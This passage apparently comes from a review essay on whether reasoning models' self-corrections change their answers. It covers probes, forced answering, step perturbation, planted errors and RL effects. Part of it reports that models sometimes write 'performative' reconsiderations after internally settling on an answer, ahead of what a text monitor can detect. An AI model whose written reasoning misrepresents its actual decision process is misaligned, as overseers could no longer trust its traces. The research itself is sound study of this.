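Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2 points, so prompting a model to reconsider doesn't reliably help, even with small models on mathematics. The Qwen2.5-7B row is based on 14,176 pairs, a small part of that model's traces.

The second pass helped most where the model had been uncertain, measured by entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, the gain was 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 in the rest. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take this as a reason to trigger reconsideration when entropy is high.

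A simpler explanation could be that the uncertain group had more wrong answers to begin with. Its first-pass accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 35.9% in the other group. With the same fix and break rates for both groups, the gain formula predicts gains of 14.2 and 6.7 points, so starting accuracy could explain most of the difference. Entropy would still be useful in practice for finding the wrong answers.

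All three wordings of the cue suggest that the first attempt was or might be wrong. For a model that is wrong two thirds of the time, that hint is usually correct. Testing a neutral request for a second look would show how much of the gain depends on the hint.

### Answers lost along the way

Datta and colleagues used forced answers to count changes, but experimenters can also use them to estimate fix and break rates within a single trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early version of the method to test whether models had settled on an answer before they finished reasoning.

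Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to five open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and added text that ends the reasoning, so the next token had to be the answer. They then took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, without needing to sample an answer.

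On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. But the models were right with no reasoning and wrong after the full trace on 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

Those figures are shares of all questions. The break rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that a model later gets wrong, is roughly between a sixth and a third on GPQA Diamond. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the initial answer is given before any reasoning, and a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

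To test whether the models gained accuracy just from having more text, Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with other text of the same length. Random tokens changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +4.2 points, and a trace from a different question mostly lowered it. The real traces added 18 to 33 points, so most of the gain came from what the model had written about the question.

A forced answer can differ from the one the model would have given on its own. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between the 90% point of the trace and the end because, in 27% of its traces, the model had written its answer in a LaTeX box, which pushed the forced answer toward the letter A. The test itself therefore caused some of that model's apparent losses.

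In another experiment, a different, usually stronger, model took over a partial trace that was leading to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model could keep reasoning, it reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases if it took over a fifth of the way in, but in only 26% to 50% if it took over at four fifths. When it had to answer immediately, it was right far less often and frequently repeated the first model's mistake. Mistakes may get harder to undo as more reasoning builds on them. But traces still heading for a wrong answer at four fifths are also likely to be on harder questions.

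### Lucky guesses

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, applies the same method to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored lower on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest thinking setting than at the one below, according to Anthropic's system card. This result motivated the post because it raised the possibility that models might sometimes find the right answer, then switch to a wrong one as they keep thinking.

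Gemma 4 12B showed answer loss on 179 of 1,198 questions (14.9%), with rates of 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA Diamond. These rates are well above those of Ballon and colleagues, who compared only the start of the trace with the end. Also counting right answers at any point in between would, by itself, give a higher rate.

The post proposes that the model passes through a state of "fragile correctness", in which it favors the right answer but further reasoning tends to move it away from that answer. As a first test, the author reran the questions that had shown answer loss. Of these, 46.8% showed it again, a far higher rate than among questions that the model had got right or had been wrong on throughout.

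Guessing can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has no idea about a four-option question and guesses afresh at nine checkpoints and once more at the end. It will probably hit the right letter somewhere along the way, and it will probably end on a wrong one:

$$(1 - 0.75^{9}) \times 0.75 \approx 0.69$$

So this model would show answer loss on 69% of such questions. With ten options, as on many MMLU-Pro questions, the figure is 55%. If Gemma 4 12B guessed like this on 40% of GPQA Diamond questions and 20% of MMLU-Pro questions, and never changed its answer on the others, it would show about the loss rates in the post. The rerun doesn't separate the two explanations, because the model will guess again on the questions where it guessed the first time. Real models don't guess afresh at every checkpoint, so this only shows that guessing could produce the observed rates.

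The post's best evidence against guessing is that about a quarter of the original cases showed a loss again, with the right answer reaching a probability above 0.9 partway through the trace. A guess shouldn't have so high a probability. But Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a high probability partway through is weak evidence that the answer wasn't a guess.

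As a sharper test, a commenter suggested keeping the trace up to the point where the model had the right answer, having the model continue from there many times, and measuring how often it ends up wrong. The author replied that a model that had only guessed right would also end up wrong most of the time. That seems correct, although the test would at least show whether the model usually loses the right answer from that point or did so by chance in one run.

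*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) takes a similar approach further by tracking the model's whole distribution of answers along the trace. It calls the right answer dominant at a point where no other answer is more likely. If the right answer is dominant at the start but not at the end, the reasoning has moved the model away from it. If it is still dominant at the end but the model gives a different answer, the error is a "stochastic miss" and not a result of the reasoning. However, an answer can be dominant with 30% of the probability, which is not far from a guess.

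The practical question is whether anyone can tell in time that the model is about to lose the right answer. The LessWrong post describes simple classifiers trained on Gemma's internal activations to predict this. Reasoning was stopped when they fired. On the questions with answer loss, accuracy rose by at most 5.2%. Stopping at the right moment would have produced the right answer on all of these questions, so the classifiers achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

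### Traces in which the model corrects itself

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, reach a more favorable result for self-correction. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of text or image questions. GPT-4o marked each response for nine behaviors, such as planning, expressing doubt and self-correction, which they define as revising or correcting a previous step or claim. For each behavior they then calculated what they call *behavioral lift*:

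$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

(Here *b* stands for a behavior, not the break rate.) Self-correction had a lift of +12.4 points in language models and +20.1 in models that also take images. Expressing doubt had lifts of −13.9 and −16.1 points, respectively, and considering alternative hypotheses made almost no difference.

Lift is the same kind of comparison that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made between traces with and without a shift, and it has the same limits. As Nyandwi and colleagues point out, a behavior with high lift may cause right answers, or it may just be common when the model is already reasoning correctly. Doubt has negative lift, but this doesn't show that it lowers accuracy, since models presumably express more doubt on questions they find hard.

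Their highest-scoring behavior was confidence that matched the strength of the model's reasoning. In language models, responses that showed it were right 99.6% of the time, against 20.0% for the rest. But GPT-4o could see the reference answer when it marked the responses, and a judge who knows that an answer is right will find it easier to call the model's confidence justified. The same knowledge could affect the marks for self-correction, if a change of mind looks more like a correction when the answer turns out right.

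One study controlled for difficulty by having Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and comparing attempts at the same problem. In the version of the model that reasons before replying, attempts with self-correction were right 26.7 percentage points more often. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who also held the problem fixed on MATH-500, found the opposite effect, a penalty of up to 8.3 points.

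Several differences could account for this. Self-correction includes fixing a single step, and small repairs may succeed more often than the changes of plan that count as reasoning shifts. Qwen3-4B is also a reasoning model that can write at length, unlike a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 750-token limit. The judging prompt that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print includes no reference answer. Running both detectors on the same traces would show how much the definition matters, but nobody has done this yet.

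The most informative of these comparisons is limited to responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error. Among these, self-correction was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a right final answer. This is closer to the comparison needed in the example of the 100 imagined attempts, between bad attempts that the model tried to repair and bad attempts that it didn't. It may still overstate the benefit of self-correction, because mistakes that are easy to notice are probably also easy to fix.

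How often models recover from a failure depends on the task. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with a detected failure, versus 17.8% for comparable models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a test of logical argument, the reasoning models recovered less often than the other models (11.1% versus 24.5%) and were also less accurate overall. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing the form of an argument helps on LogiQA2.

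The lift from self-correction was also smaller in larger models. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, it was +30.0 points for a model with 2 billion parameters and +5.9 for one with 32 billion. The gain formula predicts a drop like this if the larger model makes fewer mistakes, because it then has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones it could spoil.

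## How can one tell a real revision from one that only sounds like it?

To tell whether a revision is real, researchers have to look at the model's internal activations, or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Reading the trace is not enough, because "Wait, let me check" looks the same whether or not the answer depends on it. Researchers also have to decide what they are looking for, because a revision can be cosmetic in three senses.

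### Three senses of "cosmetic"

A passage that sounds like reconsideration may be cosmetic in three ways. The answer may be *unchanged*, meaning the model states the same answer before and after the passage. The answer may have been already *settled*, meaning the model had internally arrived at its final answer before the passage began. Or the passage may be *inert*, meaning the model would give the same answer without it, even if there had been a mistake for it to catch.

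A passage can be cosmetic in one of these senses but not in another. In the earlier trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the closing line "Let me check: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47" leaves the answer unchanged because there was no error to correct. If the model had mistakenly written 48 just before, the same line might have corrected it to 47.

The step from 53 to 47 in the same trace does change the answer. But the model's activations might have already indicated 47 before it wrote "Wait", in which case the answer was settled before the text changed. The sentence beginning with "Wait" could still matter, because without it the model might have continued from the 53 it had already written. A passage can also have no effect while the answer is still open, if a model undecided between two answers writes a paragraph of doubt that makes neither more likely.

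Kang and colleagues' survey counted unchanged answers only, so it leaves open how many of those reflections could have changed the answer.

### Reading the answer from activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to test whether activations show that a stated answer is correct. They cut each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" opened a new line of reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each piece and compared it with the reference. Zhang and colleagues then took the last layer's activations at the last token of the piece, a list of numbers *h*, and trained a probe to estimate the probability that the answer was right. In many cases the simplest kind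 of probe was good enough:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The usual score for such a probe is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, probes scored 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics benchmarks and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes trained on two of the mathematics sets scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on the puzzles, so they had not learned a general signal of correctness.

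Zhang and colleagues also found some signal before the model had written the answer. On MATH problems, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way toward the next answer and 79% accurate at the answer itself. Labeling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best, because about 77% of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were right. A high share of right answers doesn't inflate the ranking score in this way.

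Stopping the model at the first answer the probe rated above 0.85 reduced token use by 24%, with accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without stopping. Much of the later checking was therefore unnecessary, at least on average. But the probe's ratings may partly reflect how easy a question is, since most answers to easy questions are right. A stricter test would be whether the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones within the same trace. And because the probe predicts whether an answer is correct, a high rating doesn't directly show that the model had settled on that answer.

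In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model had already settled on an answer. Their probes predict which of four options the model will eventually choose. A probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which earlier tokens to weight most. At each step of a trace, they compared this probe with forced answering and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text so far and had to name the option the model had committed to, or none. If the probe can identify the final answer well before the monitor can, the model has an answer that its text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

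They ran this on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice accurately from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. They also compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of that model's reasoning was performative even on the harder GPQA Diamond questions.

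### Reconsidering a settled answer

Boppana and colleagues then checked whether models write reconsiderations when their answer is already settled. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. Reconsiderations, backtracks and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the rest.

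They conclude that such steps mostly express real uncertainty. The difference points that way, but it is only a factor of about two. If traces in the two groups were equally long, roughly a quarter of these steps would fall in the high-confidence group. If the confident traces were shorter, the share would be lower, but probably not low enough to support the abstract's statement that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes "wait" about an answer that, according to the probe, is settled.

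One example is a question about the meaning of "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the model's choice with over 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Another example shows why "settled" is hard to define. The question asked what a `print` statement outputs in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% for an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another option. If the trace had stopped at step 37, the answer would have looked settled. The 215 high-confidence traces qualify only because the probe never dropped below 90% after reaching it, and some of them may contain checks that could have overturned the answer but found nothing wrong.

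If the text only reports a change that has already happened inside the model, the probe's output should shift shortly before the reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues looked for this within windows of ten steps and got mixed results. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the reconsideration tended to come first. The pattern also changed a lot with the window size and with how large a jump counted as a shift, so neither order is well supported.

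These results all come from multiple-choice questions, where a probe has to distinguish only four answers. More basically, probes show that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using that information to produce its answer.

### Altering a step

One can test directly whether a passage is inert by changing it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this one step at a time, adding small random offsets to the numbers in a step without changing the wording. They also make a second version of the earlier steps in the same way. They then force the model to answer right after the step and record the probability it assigns to the answer it gives after its full, unaltered trace.

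Combining the two versions of the step with the two versions of what came before gives four probabilities. For the check in the trace that ends in 47, they might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Probability of answering 47 | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The top row shows whether the check was necessary. Here it hardly was, since altering it costs only 0.01. The bottom row shows whether the check can lead the model to 47 when the earlier work is wrong, and here it raises the probability by 0.60. Zhao and colleagues average the sizes of the two differences and call the result the True-Thinking Score:

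$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The check in the table scores 0.305. If the model had ignored it, both numbers in the bottom row would be about 0.10, and the score would be 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call steps at or below 0.005 "decorative".

Decorative steps are common by this measure. On MATH problems, they made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from the Nemotron model's traces and prompted it again, the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly.

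These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early calculation may score near zero simply because the model can't reach the final answer yet, with or without it. A step that mainly leads the model to a better method may score near zero for the same reason. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Altering numbers tests the arithmetic in a check, but not what the word "Wait" contributes.

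In some cases, the altered earlier steps led the model to a wrong answer even though a correct check followed them. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations of these ignored checks. With the best choice of layer, the model then gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. So at least some of the ignored checks contained information the model needed but had not used.

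### Regenerating the rest

Forcing an immediate answer leaves out whatever the model would have written next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, deal with this by replacing a step with one that is incompatible with it and letting the model write the rest of the trace again. They repeat this several times and check the final answers. The aim is to estimate the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is the probability that the answer is right with the step and wrong without it:

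$$\text{PNS}(s) = P(\text{right with } s \text{ and wrong with } s')$$

Here *s* is the original step and *s′* is its replacement. If a trace originally ended in the right answer, the estimate is roughly the share of reruns that end in a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues did this for ten questions. The average PNS was 0.41 before they pruned the steps that seemed dispensable and 0.88 afterward. They take this as evidence of a lot of redundancy, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. Some of the rise also comes from the pruning itself, because dropping the lowest scores raises the average.

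A low PNS can mean either that the step was redundant or that the model corrected the faulty replacement. A model that was excellent at correcting its own mistakes would recover from almost any bad step, so almost every step would get a low PNS. Someone has to read the regenerated text to tell useless checking from very good checking.

Chen and colleagues also studied the checks that models write after reaching an answer. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into seventeen types, mostly with an automatic labeler. Nearly all reflection was simple self-monitoring, with few attempts to work out why something had gone wrong. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, checking after the answer fixed five wrong answers, all of which were formatting errors. In QwQ's traces, it fixed none and made three right answers wrong. The results were somewhat better for a newer model, MiniMax-M2, because self-monitoring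 was more common in its correct traces.

They then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to reflect more fully, with instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives and changing strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69.3%).

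This suggests that the model was often able to fix its errors. It is weaker evidence that the fuller reflection fixed them. All 62 answers were already wrong, so the prompt could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues criticized a stopping rule in early studies of self-correction for a similar problem. There is also no comparison with just letting the model try again from the same point, which might have fixed many of the errors.

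### Planting an error

An experimenter can insert a mistake and see whether the model corrects it, rather than look for existing checks and ask whether they matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted text is "The answer is 3." Harder sets use faulty solutions to word problems and competition problems.

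Comparing the two placements separates a model that can't recognize the mistake from one that can but doesn't do so in its own text. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot*:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems it was 97.1%, meaning the model reached the right answer only about 3% as often when the mistake was in its own reply as when it appeared elsewhere. Tsui found gaps of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks outside mathematics, such as tracking objects, the average gap was 62.8%.

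Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected word problems and competition problems slightly more often when the mistake was in its own text. This is some of the best evidence that checking in reasoning models is not generally ineffective. It is also compatible with the ignored checks that Zhao and colleagues found, because Zhao's team forced an answer at once, while Tsui's models could keep writing until they had dealt with the mistake.

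Some of the 64.5% blind spot may be a habit of ending the reply. The model has to respond to a user's message, so pointing out a mistake there is natural. After a mistake in its own reply, it can stop, as chat models usually do after giving an answer. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Planted mistakes also differ from a model's own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognize the rest wherever they appeared. As Tsui says, the 64.5% figure applies to the controlled design and does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use.

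### Revising or just answering again

A model that answers the same question twice will sometimes get it right the second time, so an answer can improve without any reconsideration. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models' revisions with this baseline and with people's revisions. They prompted people and models to make a second pass, using the same instructions for both.

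In one task, MalAlgoQA, the reviser picks which of four explanations leads to a given answer to a mathematics question. In another, it guesses the rating from 1 to 10 that accompanies a film review, and is scored by mean squared error (lower is better).

| Reviser | MalAlgoQA accuracy, first and second pass | Film rating error, first and second pass |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 83.0%, 88.0% | 2.43, 2.00 |
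| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8%, 95.3% | 1.79, 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9%, 81.5% | 1.59, 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1%, 78.7% | 1.76, 2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6%, 77.5% | 2.01, 2.24 |
| Mistral Large | 75.0%, 74.3% | 1.76, 1.86 |

On film ratings, people had more room to improve. The fairest comparison is on MalAlgoQA, where people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at almost the same accuracy. People gained 5 points and Claude lost 1.4.

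Tao and colleagues also had each model answer every question ten more times without seeing its first answer. On MalAlgoQA, revising was no better than answering from scratch for any of the five models, and significantly worse for Claude. On film ratings, it was worse for all five. They report no significant gain on the third task, questions about the order of events, in the main text, but their appendix shows one, also for Claude (53.0% to 54.8%). Overall, seeing the earlier answer still didn't help.

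On MalAlgoQA, the models changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. Tao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models detect errors, but answering afresh could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each question. If it answers again from scratch, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one 20% of the time, and a wrong answer with a right one 80% of the time. It therefore changes its wrong answers at least four times as often as its right ones, without detecting any errors. With a 95% chance of being right, the ratio is at least 19. Real models are more consistent than this and repeat some wrong answers every time, so the calculation shows only that such ratios are weak evidence of error detection.

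In another test, the experimenters told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o was at chance. Llama and Mistral fixed only about 17%, so finding the error was not their only problem.

### How far the human comparison goes

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that, in general, a model without outside information can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own. This seems too strong. The people in the study had no outside information either, and they improved. The models that Ballon and colleagues tested also became more accurate as they reasoned, again without outside information. A question may contain everything needed to answer it and still take work, and a second look can help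 if the reviser does more of that work.

The format required in this study put the answer first and a comment of one or two sentences after it, so a model without a reasoning trace had to decide before writing any working. The prompt also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues used a neutral prompt for the film ratings, the models made far fewer changes and the harm shrank but did not disappear. The human results used for comparison come from about 10 to 15 crowdworkers per task.

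DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace, and it gained almost nothing on MalAlgoQA, where it already scored 94.8%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each lost about a point or less. So the study is good evidence that asking a model to review a short answer is often no better than having it try again, but it is much weaker evidence about revision inside a long trace.

*Illusions of reflection* gives models more freedom, and the results are still poor. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions for a psychological test, criticize the ones that failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, partly because the models got a second attempt at the questions that failed. Many of the new attempts also failed. When the model simply tried again, 88.8% of these failures had the same type of fault as before, compared with 84.4% when it first explained in writing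 what had gone wrong. The written criticism therefore made little difference to whether the model repeated the same type of mistake.

### When the wording does the work

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) questions the assumption, made so far in this section, that words that only sound like a revision do nothing. Epanorthosis is the rhetorical figure in which speakers go back to correct something they have just said. Boggia argues that even a phrase that starts as a verbal habit can change the answer, because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. Once the model has written "wait, let me reconsider", other lines of reasoning become more likely, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a change of mind.

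The essay measures how often models write "not X, but Y" in speeches, articles and similar texts, so it doesn't test this argument directly. But in an experiment that fits the argument closely, Tsui added the word "Wait" after a mistake planted in the model's reply and let the model continue. This removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2% for DeepSeek-V3, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without the added word (90.8%), and from 4.5% to 79.3% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off.

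The models did not generate "Wait" themselves, so prior doubt could not have caused both the word and the correction. Comparisons of traces with and without a reasoning shift can't rule out that possibility. Some of the effect may come from preventing the model from ending its reply, but the three words had different effects, which suggests that the choice of word matters as well.

Tsui also looked at how "Wait" works. In two smaller models, the activations differed consistently depending on whether a mistake was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting them toward the pattern for user mistakes made the models correct more of the mistakes planted in their own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, yet it had a large effect. It seems to work through a different mechanism, which Tsui suggests may be an association from pretraining between such words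 and the corrections that tend to follow them.

Boggia, citing Huang and colleagues, adds that self-correction is reliable only when the model has concrete information to use, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact. Adding "Wait" helped in Tsui's experiment without providing any such information, but every reply there already contained a mistake, so the word could do almost no harm. In an ordinary trace, most candidate answers are right, and "Wait" can also make the model abandon a right one. Adding it after both right and wrong answers, in traces the models wrote themselves, would measure both its fix rate and its break rate.

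## What does reinforcement learning do to revision?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes models write more checks, words such as "wait", and repetitions of an answer they have already given. It is less clear whether RL makes them change their answers more often, because most researchers have counted words and repetitions instead of changed answers. Most models already reconsider now and then before RL, when they have only learned to predict text, and RL makes this more common.

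### Reflection before any RL

DeepSeek described reconsideration as emerging while it trained R1-Zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu and colleagues tested whether it was already present before RL. They gave 500 competition problems to six base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained with RL. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had turned into R1-Zero.

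Liu and colleagues identified reflection by combining a list of phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", with judgments from GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the list because it caused too many false positives. Nearly all the base models showed reflection on some problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, interrupted a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Different model families tended to use different phrases, which the researchers attributed to differences in pretraining data.

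These counts show that reflection was present before RL, but they don't measure how often a base model reflects, because a problem counted if at least one of eight responses to it showed reflection. They also include reflection that leaves the answer unchanged.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same problems. To see whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took every problem on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 new responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective responses were no more accurate, which is about what one would expect if reflection made no difference. But, as with reasoning shifts, the comparison understates the benefit of reflection if R1-Zero reflected mostly in attempts that were already going wrong.

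### Longer responses

R1-Zero's responses were also about eight times as long as the base model's, and many readers took the growth in length as a sign of deeper reflection. Liu and colleagues found a duller cause that accounts for at least some of it. GRPO averages each response's contribution over that response's own tokens. If response *i* has advantage *A* and length |*o*|, the push on each token is proportional to

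$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, dividing by length gives each token a penalty of 0.00058 when the response is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that when it is 10,000 tokens long. Wrong responses tend to grow because longer ones receive a smaller penalty per token. Among right responses, dividing by length favors short ones.

Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Responses got longer in both runs as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses much shorter. So length is a poor measure of reflection, at least in runs that use the original formula.

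### Why some models gain more than others

If RL amplifies behaviors a model already has, a model that reconsiders more before training should gain more from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

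"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained in the same way for 250 steps on the number game Countdown. Both started out poor at the game. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more than Llama, and it did both more often as its accuracy rose. Llama did little of either at any point.

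That comparison shows only a correlation across two models, so the researchers tested the behaviors directly. Before RL, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen behaviors. With examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. With filler text of the same length, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

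Examples in which every solution was wrong worked as well as examples with correct solutions. This makes sense if Llama lacked the habit of backing out of a failed attempt. Once it had the habit, RL could reward the cases in which backtracking led to a right answer. Llama learned four behaviors from the examples. RL then strengthened checking and backtracking, and weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

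Countdown is unusually well suited to backtracking, because players search mostly by trial and error and can check each attempt with simple arithmetic. In a proof or a chemistry question, a model often can't tell as easily when it should turn back. Still, Liu and colleagues saw a related pattern on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. RL raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the same model had extra pretraining on mathematical text first, RL raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%.

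### What later work found

Later work mostly agrees with these early results from small models. *Select and Improve* (2026) treats the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 as a strategy from pretraining that RL amplified. It adds that RL can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems rather than settle on one. If that holds for backtracking, RL could teach a model when to use it, even though the model could already backtrack.

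*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a case in which models had too little ability for RL to amplify. It applied GRPO to models that were weak at reasoning in Korean, then gave them 200 mathematics problems together with wrong solutions from before the training. RL had not brought out self-correction in Korean, but it had not much improved their Korean reasoning in general either, so the models may have lacked the mathematical ability rather than the habit of revising.

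The main qualification comes from a chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen before RL. The models learned first from human games, then from traces that list possible continuations, and finally through GRPO on puzzles, with a reward only for a complete solution. At each step, Shen and colleagues compared how probable the right move was before and after RL.

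On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a right move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored.

"Amplification" can therefore mean making a common habit more frequent or a rare one common. RL on outcomes can still only reward behavior that the model produces at least occasionally. Shen and colleagues also found that, after RL, the models considered more alternatives and were more likely to choose the best one they had listed. This resembles better revision, although the traces contain only chess moves and no stated second thoughts.

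### Credit for late checks

RL can amplify a habit that contributes nothing to the answer, because the reward goes to the whole response. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in traces that continue after reaching the right answer.

They go through the trace sentence by sentence. After each sentence, a program tries to extract an answer and checks it against the reference. Let *k*\* be the first sentence at which this yields the right answer, and *K* the last sentence of the trace. The training signal from the trace is then approximately

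$$g \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{Z}\left(\sum_{s \le k^*}\psi_s + \sum_{k^* < s \le K}\psi_s\right)\right]$$

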